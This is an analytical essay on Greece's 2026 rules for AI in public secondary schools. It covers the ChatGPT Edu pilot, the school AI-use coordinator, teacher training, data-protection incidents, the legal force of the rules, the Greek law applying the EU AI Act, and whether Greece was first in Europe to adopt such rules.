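Under the rules, both teachers and pupils may decline to use AI, so Μαντενιώτης's description of it as optional for teachers and unavoidable for pupils is only half true. A teacher who declines in effect decides for the whole class, because pupils may not use AI without her supervision. A pupil who declines decides only for himself, and pupils can't demand a lesson with AI.

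Optional use seems right for a single lesson, because the teacher is responsible for it. Over three years, though, it may leave some pupils knowing much less about AI than others. One pupil might have four teachers who use AI and leave school knowing when to distrust a chatbot, while her friend in the next class has no teachers who use it. If the ministry wants every pupil to learn this, it could add a few lessons about AI to the curriculum. Pupils could study how chatbots invent book titles, for example, without using one themselves.

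Teachers may also feel pressure to take part, particularly in a school that the ministry has picked for a prestigious pilot. The rule against career effects should protect them. A head who criticises a teacher for refusing to use ChatGPT Edu breaks the rule. A head who gives a teacher a better appraisal merely for using it arguably does too, though praising a good lesson that happened to involve AI is harmless.

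### When pupils use AI at home anyway

Outside school, Μαντενιώτης's word "unavoidable" fits better. If most of a class has a chatbot explain the homework, a pupil who doesn't is competing with better-informed classmates, and no ministerial decision can remove that disadvantage. The teacher can reduce it by explaining the difficult step in class, so that nobody needs a chatbot to start the homework.

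The ban on unauthorised tools probably doesn't apply to pupils' own use at home. The homework rule doesn't rule out help that falls short of doing the assignment, and pupils will mostly get that help from ordinary chatbots that no school has approved. If the ban covered them, a pupil who asked ChatGPT to explain a theorem would break it even if he wrote the whole proof himself. It makes more sense to read the ban as covering tools used in lessons or set by a teacher. A teacher who tells pupils to "ask ChatGPT at home" has arguably set the tool, and should get approval first.

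Home use is also unequal, because some families pay for better models. If pupils are going to use AI, a school account gives the poorest of them the same version as everyone else. This is a decent argument for the pilot, but it would be stronger if the pilot covered more than 20 schools.

### The case for the partnership

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis argued at the launch that AI would make teachers more productive by helping them organise lessons and cutting their paperwork. The English trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation supports the claim about lessons, though the time saved was modest. He also argued that pupils were already using such tools widely, and that the task was to make the tools improve learning. Zacharaki called generative AI "an ally of education and not … a substitute for it".

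OpenAI also points to existing use. Weekly use of ChatGPT in Greece had grown sevenfold in a year, and nearly 60% of users were under 35. The company argues that education should prepare Greeks to benefit economically from AI. At the July conference, Duff Gordon accepted that AI must not become a machine for ready-made answers, and called for clear rules, protection for pupils and equal access.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in pupils getting used to its product, and its figures support teaching pupils about AI more than teaching them with ChatGPT. But the company has tried to address the worry about ready-made answers with a "study mode", in which ChatGPT asks questions and gives hints, much like the tutor that did no harm in the Turkish trial. When OpenAI introduced study mode in 2025, pupils could switch it off at any time, so it would not stop a pupil in a hurry from getting a ready-made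 answer.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *The experiment* reports that some pupils and teachers fear that algorithms will replace human thinking. The 22 signatories of the open letter object that the ministry consulted neither group before signing.

### Starting in selective schools

Fotopoulou's *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* criticises the government for starting in selective public schools while the rest of the system lacks teachers and sound buildings. This criticism applies more to the model schools, which admit pupils by examination, than to the experimental schools, which usually admit them by lottery. It also applies less clearly to the Onassis schools, because the Onassis Foundation is giving €160 million to 22 public schools in areas with social difficulties, according to its *Public Onassis Schools*. OpenAI says the partners chose the pilot schools to reflect regional and socio-economic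 diversity, but the open letter's signatories still wanted to see the criteria.

The closest thing to a government reply is about staffing, not AI. In the Greek Ministry of Education's *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 5709/28-5-2026* (2026), Zacharaki denies that the Onassis schools create a multi-tier school system. She writes that they need more highly qualified teachers to develop methods and tools that will then spread to other schools.

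It is reasonable to begin with well-staffed schools, where problems with new software do less damage. But their results are a poor basis for expansion, because ChatGPT Edu may work for specially selected teachers with seminars and a foundation's support and still fail in an understaffed EPAL. The ministry would need a second trial in ordinary schools before any national expansion.

### Depending on one company

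Fotopoulou's larger objection is that Greece has chosen to depend on an American company instead of building its own capacity. Her main evidence is that in 2026 the US, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. The US later eased the restrictions, and Fotopoulou accepts that nothing points to a ban on ChatGPT Edu. Still, the episode shows that a foreign government can cut off a service for reasons unrelated to Greek schools.

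Losing the most advanced model would matter less to a lykeio than she suggests. A chatbot doesn't need frontier research ability to explain photosynthesis, and several companies could supply an adequate one. More ordinary risks seem more likely, such as a higher price once the foundation stops paying, or a change to a function that teachers have built their lessons around. Because the memorandum isn't binding, it gives the ministry little protection against either.

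Poulou and her colleagues asked whether the ministry had considered open models, which anyone can download, examine and run on their own computers. They overstate their case when they claim that the EU AI Act points schools towards such models. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source developers but doesn't specify which kind of model schools should choose. Their practical argument is better, because the state already keeps myschool's data on its own machines in Patras, with a backup in Athens and no outside cloud, and could in principle keep pupils' chats the same way.

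Running a chatbot for thousands of pupils at once takes far more computing power than storing their absence records, and the ministry would also need staff to maintain the filters and updates that OpenAI now handles. A cheaper precaution is to secure a contractual right to export everything and to try a second tool in a few of the 20 schools. Teachers can take an even simpler precaution by keeping their instructions and worksheets in an ordinary document as well as in a custom GPT, so that they can paste them into another chatbot.

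## The AI-use coordinator and teacher training

The AI-use coordinator is a teacher who monitors whether people in the school use AI tools properly, coordinates the participation of pupils and teachers, and is the contact for safety and data protection, according to the announcement that Orthodoxia News Agency reprinted. Each school also needs someone to remind teachers to keep copies of their worksheets outside the chatbot, and under the May decision that will probably be the coordinator.

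How much work the first task involves depends on the meaning of the Greek verb *parakolouthei*, which can mean anything from watching to monitoring. Cedefop translates it as "oversee". If coordinators only have to watch, they can keep a list of the tools in use and ask colleagues how their lessons went, but overseeing may mean having to tell a colleague to stop using an app. The ministries don't mention any power to do this, so if the colleague refuses, the coordinator presumably has to go to the head teacher.

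Coordinating participation could mean tracking which classes use which tool and how many pupils have declined. A list of the pupils who declined would be personal data. The coordinator only needs to know how many pupils want the other task, for example three in a class of 25, and the class teacher can keep the names to herself.

### Who gets the job

Neither the announcement nor Cedefop's account covers how a school chooses its coordinator, whether the coordinator gets training first, or whether the post brings extra pay or fewer teaching hours. Schools could copy the procedure they already have for selecting the teacher in charge of the computer lab. Under the 2020 circular *Επιλογή και αρμοδιότητες Υπεύθυνου/ης Σχολικού Εργαστηρίου Πληροφορικής*, interested teachers come forward and the teachers' assembly proposes one of them.

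Few teachers may volunteer, because Greek schools already have many such posts. *Λειτουργία Εκπαιδευτικών Ομίλων* (2022), a ministerial decision, covers an "intra-school coordinator" and a mentor, and schools also have a school life counsellor. If a different teacher holds each post, five of the 12 teachers in a small gymnasio could have an extra job.

The coordinator's workload could be considerable. Suppose ten lessons a week in a school involve AI and the coordinator spends ten minutes on each, checking the tool beforehand or hearing about a problem afterwards. That would take 100 minutes a week, or a little more than two 45-minute lessons.

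Greece could give every coordinator two lessons off a week. The education ministry counts 13,842 schools at all levels, according to Έθνος's *EduPlan.AI* (2026). If about a quarter of them are secondary schools, which is a rough assumption, Greece needs about 3,460 coordinators, one for each. Their time off would total about 6,900 lessons a week, which roughly 350 teachers could cover at 20 lessons each. By comparison, the ministry appointed 5,259 permanent teachers this year.

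AI use is voluntary for teachers, but every school needs a coordinator, even if nobody there uses AI in lessons. The coordinator would still have work to do at such a school, because the pupils use AI at home. The ministries don't say whether a teacher can refuse the post.

### The head, the data protection officer and the informatics teacher

The head teacher has authority that the coordinator lacks. *Σύντομος οδηγός λειτουργίας σχολικής μονάδας*, a short guide to running a school, reproduces the rule that makes the head responsible for administration and teaching. The head must also make the school a place where teachers receive training, so the head keeps that duty even when the coordinator organises a workshop.

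The GDPR requires every public authority to have a data protection officer, though several authorities can share one. The officer must know data protection law, advise on it and check that the organisation follows it. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do this, and the officer reports to the organisation's top management. The announcement does not give the coordinator this independence or require the coordinator to have any legal knowledge.

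Making the same person both coordinator and data protection officer would be a mistake. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the X-FAB Dresden case that an officer has a conflict of interest if her other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A coordinator who helps choose the school's chatbot comes close to this. Her role as contact makes more sense if she answers simple questions, such as whether a pupil may upload a class photograph (they may not), and passes hard ones to the officer.

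The informatics teacher is the obvious candidate for coordinator, though the ministries neither require this choice nor rule it out. Informatics teachers are likely to understand logins and settings better than their colleagues. But many of the problems will be about essays, and a teacher of Greek may be quicker to see when a chatbot has done the part of an assignment that mattered, so it would be odd to exclude either.

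### A medical note in a chatbot

Suppose Eleni gives her PE teacher a doctor's note about her epilepsy, and the teacher leaves it on a desk. Nikos, who is 16, photographs the note. In a history lesson on Friday he uploads the picture to the school's chatbot and asks what the medicine is for. At noon a classmate tells the history teacher what Nikos did.

Nikos has entered a name and health data, both of which the decision forbids. The teacher should write down the time, the tool and the account, then have him delete the chat and the photograph. She shouldn't photograph the screen as evidence, because that would create another copy of the note. Deleting the chat may not remove it from the company's servers straight away, so somebody also has to ask the company to erase it.

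The coordinator is the natural person to tell next, because she is the contact for data protection and should know which company runs the tool. The head deals with Nikos and the two families. The data protection officer advises on whether this is a personal data breach, which the GDPR defines as a breach of security that leads, for instance, to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. It probably is, because the school left the note where a pupil could photograph it.

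The controller, which may be the ministry, then has to notify the Hellenic Data Protection Authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. If it became aware at noon on Friday, the deadline would be noon on Monday. The ministry could argue that it didn't know until the coordinator rang on Monday morning, but a cautious school would assume that the 72 hours began when the teacher found out.

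The GDPR requires the controller to tell Eleni only if the breach is likely to put her at high risk. One deleted chat may not meet that standard. The head should tell her anyway, because half the class may know about her epilepsy by Monday. The school life counsellor could talk to her about it.

The case would be different if Eleni had sent Nikos the picture herself. The school would then have lost nothing, although her note would still be in a school account. If Nikos had also used his own phone at home, the GDPR probably wouldn't apply to him, since it exempts purely personal activities. The coordinator could do little about the tool, but the head could still act if Nikos passed the chatbot's answer round the class.

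The announcement lists incident handling as a training topic but gives no procedure. It doesn't say whether the teacher has to inform the coordinator, whom the coordinator informs, how quickly, or what happens to Nikos. The ministry could settle most of this in a single page. That page should include the data protection officer's telephone number and provide for a deputy, since the coordinator may be ill that Friday or may have caused the incident herself.

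### One event a year

Every school has to hold at least one information event a year for pupils and parents. The ministries do not specify its length or content, so a one-hour slide presentation would seem to be enough.

A meeting for parents is much better held in September than in May, because the homework rule applies from the first assignment. Parents mostly need to know what help a child may get from a chatbot, how to decline AI in lessons, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Without using any pupil's data, a teacher could also ask a chatbot on the projector for five books about the town's history and have the parents look them up.

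An event during school hours suits pupils but excludes many working parents, who could more easily attend in the evening. The wording "at least one" allows a school to hold both. A school with many immigrant families could add a page in their languages, since pupils with weak Greek have the most to lose from a misunderstanding about AI and homework.

### What teachers will learn

The announcement lists five training topics: how AI works, its risks and biases, personal data, prompting (how to word a request to a chatbot) and incident handling. It omits how to set and mark homework when every pupil has a chatbot, which may be the topic many teachers need most. Training in prompting, for example, doesn't help a teacher decide whether an outline from ChatGPT is "a significant extent" of an essay.

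It is also unclear who must provide the training. The Greek text says that training will take place but does not name an organiser. Cedefop writes that schools must organise it, which would mean that even a small island gymnasio has to find its own trainer.

The IEP has to approve the courses to ensure consistent quality, which should protect schools from companies that sell product demonstrations as training. But chatbots change every few months, so an approved course can go out of date while teachers are still taking it. The IEP could approve the fixed parts, such as data protection, and let trainers update the examples. A coordinator presumably doesn't need approval to spend ten minutes showing a colleague how to delete a chat.

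The length of the courses also matters. *Reviewing the evidence on how teacher professional development affects student achievement* (Yoon and colleagues, 2007) found only nine studies that met its standards. Programmes of 14 hours or less had no significant effect on pupils' results, while longer ones generally had one. The studies are few and covered primary school subjects, not AI, but they give reason to doubt that a single afternoon of training will change much.

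### 1,044 teachers

The largest relevant figure is for GenAI Empowered Educators, a programme run by the IEP and The Tipping Point with support from Piraeus Bank. Its second cycle trained 1,044 teachers, according to Skai's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην τάξη* (2026). More than 67% of them work in schools outside the main urban centres, from Alexandroupoli near the Turkish border to the islands of Koufonisia. This is encouraging because teachers there have the farthest to travel to any other course.

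The 1,044 teachers came from all levels of education, so fewer than that work in secondary schools. The programme reached about 0.7% of Greece's more than 145,000 permanent teachers at all levels. Even if each of the 1,044 worked in a different secondary school, about 70% of the estimated 3,460 secondary schools would have no teacher from this training cycle. Coordinators will therefore often start without this training, though they may have had some elsewhere, such as in the pilot schools' own seminars.

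Twice as many people took part as the year before. Skai interprets this as a sign of growing interest, but it could equally mean that the organisers offered more places. The first cycle ran before the decision existed, so the programme wasn't originally designed to teach these rules. If the IEP approved this course under the decision, it would be checking its own work, so an outside evaluation would help.

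Training may do less for privacy than the ministries hope. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system through eight months of simulated scam emails. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. Typing a pupil's name into a chatbot is different from falling for a scam, but busy people do both even when they know the rule. A tool that warns teachers before they send a pupil's name might prevent more of these disclosures than another seminar.

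### The Innovation Centres

Greece has also set up 13 Innovation Centres, one for each regional education directorate, which began operating in the 2025–26 school year. They offer pupils and teachers workshops on robotics, extended reality and AI, according to *Greece* (2026) by Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems. The Diophantus computer institute, which also runs the Panhellenic School Network, works with the IEP to design and evaluate the centres' teaching.

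The centres could train the coordinators fairly quickly. Each centre would serve about 266 secondary schools on average, so training 20 coordinators at a time would take 14 sessions, or one a week between September and Christmas. Meeting in person for a day would also let coordinators work through cases like the medical note and learn whom to call. The coordinator from Koufonisia would have to travel by boat and perhaps stay overnight, so she might prefer a video call.

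Eurydice describes the centres' work in general and doesn't mention coordinators, so this is only a possibility. The centres have something the coordinators could use, a ministerial decision on staffing, *Στελέχωση και λειτουργία των Κέντρων Καινοτομίας*.

### The 2026–27 school year

It is unclear how many schools had named a coordinator when lessons began in September 2026, or whether the ministry had sent schools a circular explaining the job. Zacharaki presented her plans for the year to the cabinet on 24 August. Έθνος's summary lists new appointments, renovations, lockers, interactive whiteboards and digital tools. It does not mention coordinators, but a newspaper could easily leave out such a minor post.

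The ministry was also aiming to have about 30,000 substitute teachers in place by 8 September. Substitutes usually work on contracts that end with the school year, so a school that appoints one as coordinator may lose her and her knowledge of its tools in June. Permanent teachers are a safer choice where a school has enough of them.

### What teachers think

Μαντενιώτης interviewed two primary teachers. Maria, 34, from a school in East Attica, has caught pupils copying AI answers and talks to them about better ways to use the tools. Vasilis, 32, had a fourth-year pupil who made a history presentation with AI and then edited it. A classmate reported the boy, but Vasilis didn't mind. He says teachers who demonstrate AI often get tips from their pupils. One pupil asked him whether he had heard of ChatGPT.

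Both work in schools that the decision doesn't cover, so neither can turn to a coordinator under it, but their experience is still relevant to the training. Pupils may well know more than their teacher about what a chatbot can do, but they are less likely to notice when it makes a mistake about the Peloponnesian War. A history teacher can teach them to spot such mistakes without being good at writing prompts.

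In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στο σχολείο* (2026), a talk on the website of the primary teachers' federation (DOE), Professor Alivizos Sofos of the University of the Aegean asked what changes in a school when AI is more than a tool and becomes an environment that produces language, knowledge and feedback. The five training topics mostly cover how to use AI as a tool and what its hazards are, so they would barely address this broader question.

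The talk gives Sofos's view, not the position of DOE or of OLME, the federation of secondary teachers, whose members would do the coordinator's job. Two teachers' anecdotes can't represent parents' associations, which have their own interests. The ministry's assurance that AI use won't affect teachers' careers addresses one likely worry, but not the coordinator's hours.

### A certificate for 15-year-olds

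The EU has begun work on a certificate of AI competence for 15-year-olds, planned for the 2027–28 school year, as Camba (2026) reported for Euronews in November. Greek pupils turn 15 around the time they move from the gymnasio to the lykeio, so many of the first candidates would be in the gymnasio now.

Greece has about 1.27 million pupils across 14 school years, including two of kindergarten. That is roughly 90,000 pupils in each year group, or 3,600 classes of 25. If most pupils are to earn the certificate, schools will need far more teachers who can explain AI than one coordinator each.

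The certificate could also conflict with the pupil's right to decline AI. If the test requires her to use a chatbot, a school that respects her choice will also have to tell her that declining may prevent her from getting the certificate.

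## How binding the rules are and whether Greece was first in Europe

How well a pupil can defend her right to decline AI depends partly on the legal force of the May decision. Governments have issued three kinds of text on AI to schools, which differ in how binding they are: advice, official frameworks and legal rules. Schools are free not to follow advice. A ministry adopts an official framework as policy and expects schools to follow it, but a school that ignores it breaks no law. A legal rule binds everyone it covers, and a court can annul an official act that breaches it.

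The European Commission's guidelines for teachers are advice. The Greek decision is a legal rule, because the ministers issued it as a regulation.

### The law behind the decision

Under Article 43 of the Greek constitution, a law can let ministers regulate only specific, local, technical or detailed matters. The ministries' announcement, which Orthodoxia News Agency reprinted, doesn't name the law behind the AI decision. Greek ministerial decisions normally cite the law they are based on in their opening lines, so the Government Gazette is the place to look for it.

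The ministers can regulate only what the enabling law allows. A power to make rules about tests and homework would cover the exam ban, but it might not cover a deepfake that a pupil makes at home outside school hours. Someone with a legitimate interest normally has 60 days from publication to ask the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to annul a decision that exceeds the ministers' powers.

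The decision binds pupils, teachers and heads in public secondary schools. It also binds the education ministry, which must follow the rules until it amends them, so the ChatGPT Edu pilot has to comply. It doesn't directly bind a parent who asks a chatbot to write her son's essay, or OpenAI, though a school could put the same limits on OpenAI through a contract.

### What can follow a breach

The ministries don't mention any penalty for breaking the rules, but other laws already give schools and regulators ways to respond, so the rules aren't optional.

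| Breach | Who can respond | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil uses a chatbot on her phone in a test | Teacher and school | No credit for the answer, a suspension for using the phone |
| A pupil hands in a chatbot's essay | Teacher | No credit, or a new essay written in class |
| A teacher enters a pupil's health data | Head teacher, data protection authority | Staff discipline, a reprimand or fine for the school or ministry |
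| Software alone decides that a pupil fails the year | Ministry, data protection authority, court | A new assessment, annulment of the result |

Greece's 2024 school rules set a one-day suspension for pupils who use a phone at school. A pupil who consults ChatGPT on her phone during a test therefore faces that penalty regardless of what the AI decision says. There is no similar set penalty for handing in an essay written by a chatbot, so two schools could treat the same essay differently.

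Permanent teachers are civil servants, and the penalties for a breach of duty range from a written reprimand to dismissal. A teacher who once forgot to delete a name from a worksheet should get a reminder rather than a disciplinary case, but one who kept uploading medical reports after the head told her to stop would have a much weaker defence.

The data protection authority can fine public bodies up to €10 million under a 2019 law. In 2024 it fined the interior ministry €400,000 after the email addresses of Greek voters abroad reached a politician. The fine for uploading one worksheet would presumably be far smaller. The Authority enforces the GDPR, not the ministers' decision itself. A teacher who types "one pupil got 14" into a chatbot may therefore break the Greek ban on entering marks, but the Authority would have nothing to investigate because nobody could identify the pupil.

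A binding rule is useful even without a fine, because courts can annul a result that a school reached unlawfully, although they are reluctant to mark exam papers themselves. A pupil who failed the year because of a mark that no teacher checked could use the ban on fully automated assessment to challenge the result. If the ban were only advice, the pupil would have to rely on the GDPR or on general principles of administrative law.

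Few families will hire a lawyer over a term mark, but they can complain for free to the Greek Ombudsman, who also protects children's rights. The Ombudsman can't order the school to change the mark, but can make a case much more easily when the school has broken a written rule than when it has ignored a sensible recommendation.

### Greece's law applying the EU AI Act

The AI decision was already in force when Greece settled who would enforce the EU AI Act. Papastergiou's ministry put a bill out for public consultation from 21 June to 6 July 2026, according to To Vima (2026). A parliamentary committee considered the bill from 9 to 15 July, and Parliament then passed it as Law 5321/2026.

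Carassava's *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law* places Greece among the first EU states to complete this step. The Act required every member state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and Denmark had passed its own law that May. Greece was almost a year late, but could still be among the first because so many other governments were even later.

Under the law, the data protection authority does most of the supervising and enforces the duty to disclose deepfakes. The telecommunications regulator, EETT, designates the bodies that check AI products and runs a centre that gives the other authorities technical help.

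The Hellenic Parliament's research service explains the choice in *Έκθεση επί του νομοσχεδίου «Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689»*. The Authority has constitutionally guaranteed independence and staff who already know how to assess threats to people's rights. The research service also lists education among the critical sectors where the growing use of AI endangers dignity, personal data and equal treatment.

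An independent supervisor matters for schools because the education ministry chooses tools, runs pilots and employs the teachers. The Hellenic Parliament's bill, *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689*, requires the ministry to give the Authority the information it asks for by the deadline it sets. The Authority can warn, reprimand or fine public bodies as well as companies, and must publish the names of those it penalises. When deciding on a penalty, it may consider whether the organisation had trained its people to understand AI, so inadequate teacher training could count against the ministry.

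For now, the Authority has limited powers under the Act over AI in schools. It can stop a school from using software that reads pupils' emotions, but it can't yet enforce the high-risk duties for marking tools, because an amending regulation of 8 July, listed on the Hellenic DPA's *Artificial intelligence* page, postponed them to December 2027. Until then, a parent who objects to a marking tool will mostly have to rely on the GDPR. The school, not the Authority, decides whether a pupil wrote her own essay.

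Under the bill, the authorities that supervise products such as machinery and toys have 30 days to decide whether a complaint falls to them and 60 days to assess it. The bill sets no such deadlines for complaints that the data protection authority handles itself, including those about marking software. If the complaint is also about personal data, the GDPR lets the parent go to court after three months without news.

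The Authority will also need staff, and for the first two years the bill allows it to bring in civil servants from other services under simplified rules. They would have to divide their time between schools, banks, employers and hospitals.

### A register of the state's AI

The bill also sets up a register of AI systems in the public sector, which may affect schools sooner than the high-risk duties. A public body must declare a system before using it. Bodies that were already using one when the law took effect have until 31 December 2026 to declare it. ChatGPT Edu seems to fall under this deadline, since the pilot started in 2025.

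The declaration has to cover the system's purpose, the data that goes in and comes out, the decisions it supports, the risks to groups such as people with disabilities, and any impact assessment the law requires. Members of parliament and the signatories of the open letter wanted much of this information about the pilot. The Hellenic Parliament text doesn't provide for public access to the register, though, so parents may still have to ask for it.

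The bill puts each central government body's data officer in charge of filing declarations. Public schools belong to the education ministry, so the ministry can presumably file once for all 20 pilot schools, which would spare each lykeio from filing separately for the same chatbot. A tool that one school has chosen for itself is a harder case. The AI-use coordinator would at least have to tell the ministry that the school uses it.

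Two smaller provisions of the bill could also affect schools. One adds the AI Act to the laws covered by Greece's whistleblower protection, which should help a teacher who reports that her school is using banned software. The other makes it a crime, punishable by a prison sentence and a fine, to remove the label that marks a deepfake as artificial. A pupil who crops the "made with AI" label off a classmate's harmless video before posting it could therefore face a more serious penalty than the classmate who made it.

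### Two claims about being first

The claim that these are Greece's first national rules on AI in schools is well supported. The ministries made the claim in their announcement, and Cedefop repeats it for secondary education. Greece had already regulated how public bodies use AI in a chapter of a 2022 law. The new law repeals that chapter.

In *Greece First in EU to Bind AI in Classrooms by Law*, published by the news site iefimerida, Carassava wrote that Greece had become the first EU member state with a binding legal framework for AI in secondary schools. In *Digital Guardrails*, also published by iefimerida, Carassava more cautiously called Greece "one of the first European nations" to codify AI ethics in schools after the AI Act.

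The ministries' announcement doesn't support the claim that Greece was first in Europe. Its Greek headline means that Greece is establishing a comprehensive framework "for the first time", and Protothema translated it that way. The framework can be Greece's first even if other countries adopted theirs much earlier. A reporter could easily turn the phrase into "Greece is the first", especially in a story about a minister addressing 26 other governments.

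### What other EU countries had already done

Several EU countries had published something on AI in schools before May 2026:

| Country | Date | Form | Schools | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2025 | Guide to existing law | Educational institutions | List the AI tools and judge whether their use is lawful |
| France | June 2025 | Official framework | Primary and secondary | No AI-made homework without the teacher's permission |
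| Italy | August 2025 | Guidelines adopted by decree | All levels | Check the risks before adopting a tool |
| Cyprus | October 2025 | Policy text and guidelines | Primary and secondary | Use AI to support learning, with teaching aims first |
| Lithuania | January 2026 | Guidelines | Schools, if they wish | Write the school's own AI rules |
| Greece | May 2026 | Ministerial decision | Public secondary | No AI in tests unless the teacher provides for it |

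Italy is the hardest case for the claim. Its education minister adopted the guidelines by decree nine months before the Greek decision. A decree is a legal act, but it doesn't turn every recommendation in the guidelines into a rule. The Italian guidelines mostly describe how schools should introduce AI responsibly, with head teachers in the main role, while the Greek ministers tell pupils and teachers directly what they may not do.

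In September 2025 Italy's parliament passed a national AI law that requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. The rule is binding and covers most pupils in Italian lower secondary schools, but it isn't specific to schools and applies equally to AI use at home.

The French framework is close to the Greek decision in content. Pupils may use generative AI in class from about age 13, and staff and pupils may not enter personal data into public tools. The French ministry treats it as cheating when a pupil has AI do all or part of an assignment without the teacher's explicit permission and without reworking the result. French teachers can therefore let pupils use AI for assignments in ways that the Greek homework rule appears to forbid even with a teacher's approval. But the ministry issued these rules as a framework for use, not as a decree or an order.

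Cyprus shares Greece's language and many of its concerns. Its education ministry presented a policy text with guidelines in Nicosia on 16 October 2025, seven months before Greece acted, and included primary schools, which Greece left out. The ministry's slides from the launch list principles such as a supporting role for AI, the priority of pedagogy, and fair and equal access. The policy fits the middle degree of force, because Cypriot teachers can expect their ministry to take it seriously but it doesn't have the form of a regulation.

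The Danish guide explains laws that already bind schools but is not itself binding. A school that ignores it may well break the GDPR. Croatia issued guidelines in February 2026. The Bulgarian education ministry's guidance is expressly not mandatory, according to Az-buki, a Bulgarian education newspaper.

Lithuania gave its schools the most freedom. The Lithuanian Ministry of Education, Science and Sport's *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026) explains that the guidelines should help schools write their own rules but does not require them to. A national centre for educational technology advises schools that do. Lithuania will chair the education ministers' meetings when it takes over the rotating presidency of the EU Council in January 2027, so Zacharaki discussed shared priorities with it at the Brussels meeting in May, although its approach differs from hers.

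None of these seven countries clearly had what Greece adopted, a national regulation written specifically for AI in schools, with direct bans for pupils and teachers. They therefore don't disprove the claim that Greece was first, if the claim is limited to that kind of regulation, but 19 other member states still need to be checked. In Germany, the 16 states run their own schools, so a state could have added a rule on AI to its school regulations without anyone outside noticing.

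The claim that Greece was first in Europe is wrong if "binding rules" includes general ones. Countries had banned unauthorised help in national exams long before ChatGPT, and a candidate who secretly uses a chatbot in the French baccalauréat breaks the same rules as one who uses hidden notes. It is more accurate to describe Greece as "one of the first".

### Why the EU can't simply copy the Greek rules

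The Council conclusions on teachers and AI couldn't require other countries to follow Greece, because the EU treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schools to the member states. The EU can support them, for example with money and recommendations, but may not harmonise their education laws. Each government therefore decides whether to put the conclusions into binding rules or only into guidance.

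The AI Act binds schools because the EU adopted it under its powers over the single market and personal data, not as an education law. It therefore regulates a marking tool in much the same way as software for screening job applicants. No EU law is likely to set how much of a history essay a chatbot may write.

### The case for binding rules

A legal rule should protect a pupil in an island gymnasio as well as one in a well-staffed school in Athens. If the rules were voluntary, schools with a keen head and a good informatics teacher would probably write careful policies, and the rest might write none. Pupils whose parents know least about AI would then be the most likely to have no protection against, say, a teacher uploading their medical notes.

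Writing policies also takes time. If three teachers at each of Greece's roughly 3,460 secondary schools spent ten hours each on one, they would use about 104,000 hours, much of it reaching the same conclusions about names and photographs. Some of that time would be well spent, because teachers who have argued about a rule tend to understand it, but schools don't each need to debate whether to put health data into a chatbot.

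Binding rules can also make it clearer to teachers what is allowed. Σμαροπούλου (2025), in *Εκπαιδευτικός νομικός αναλφαβητισμός στην ψηφιακή εποχή*, calls teachers' weak grasp of the law on AI "legal illiteracy". A short list of bans is easier to learn than the GDPR. A teacher can also show it to a head who wants her to let software mark the end-of-year papers, or to a parent who asks why his daughter can't practise English with a chatbot.

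This only works where the rule is clear. A teacher can follow "no names", but she has to guess what "to a significant extent" means. A vague regulation may even be worse than vague advice, because a teacher who guesses wrong has broken a legal rule rather than just made a poor choice. She may reasonably decide that it is safest to avoid AI altogether.

### The case for guidance

AI tools change faster than most laws. A ban on voice samples made sense to ministers worried about companies collecting children's voices, but it would also stop a pupil from using a program that processes speech entirely on the school's own computer and keeps none of it. If the rule were only guidance, a school could judge that program on its merits, but under a binding ban it has to wait for the ministers to change the rule.

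The EU published the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties in its Official Journal only on 24 July 2026, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1 Aug 2026* (2026). The duties were due to start nine days later, so anyone preparing a school's marking tool for August had spent months not knowing whether the deadline would hold.

The objection is weaker against the Greek decision, because ministers can amend it without going back to Parliament as long as they stay within the enabling law. To allow speech programs that store nothing, they would have to issue a new decision and publish it in the Gazette. But future ministers could remove a protection just as quickly.

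Schools also differ. A vocational lykeio that trains computer technicians has good reasons to use AI more often than a gymnasio where 12-year-olds are still learning to write a paragraph. The Greek rules allow for this difference in tests, by permitting controlled use, but much less in homework.

Schools can also ignore guidance, which is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A pupil may permanently lose her privacy if her school ignores advice on health data, whereas ignoring advice on how to write prompts leads to worse answers. The best candidates for binding rules are therefore those where a mistake does lasting harm and new technology is unlikely to change the right answer. Two examples are keeping pupils' medical records out of chatbots and having a person decide who fails the year.

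The question of how much of an outline a chatbot may write is much better suited to guidance, with examples from real school subjects and a new edition every year. Greece could still publish such guidance under the existing decision. The French permission rule would be a good starting point, though Greek ministers would have to amend the homework rule before adopting it in full.
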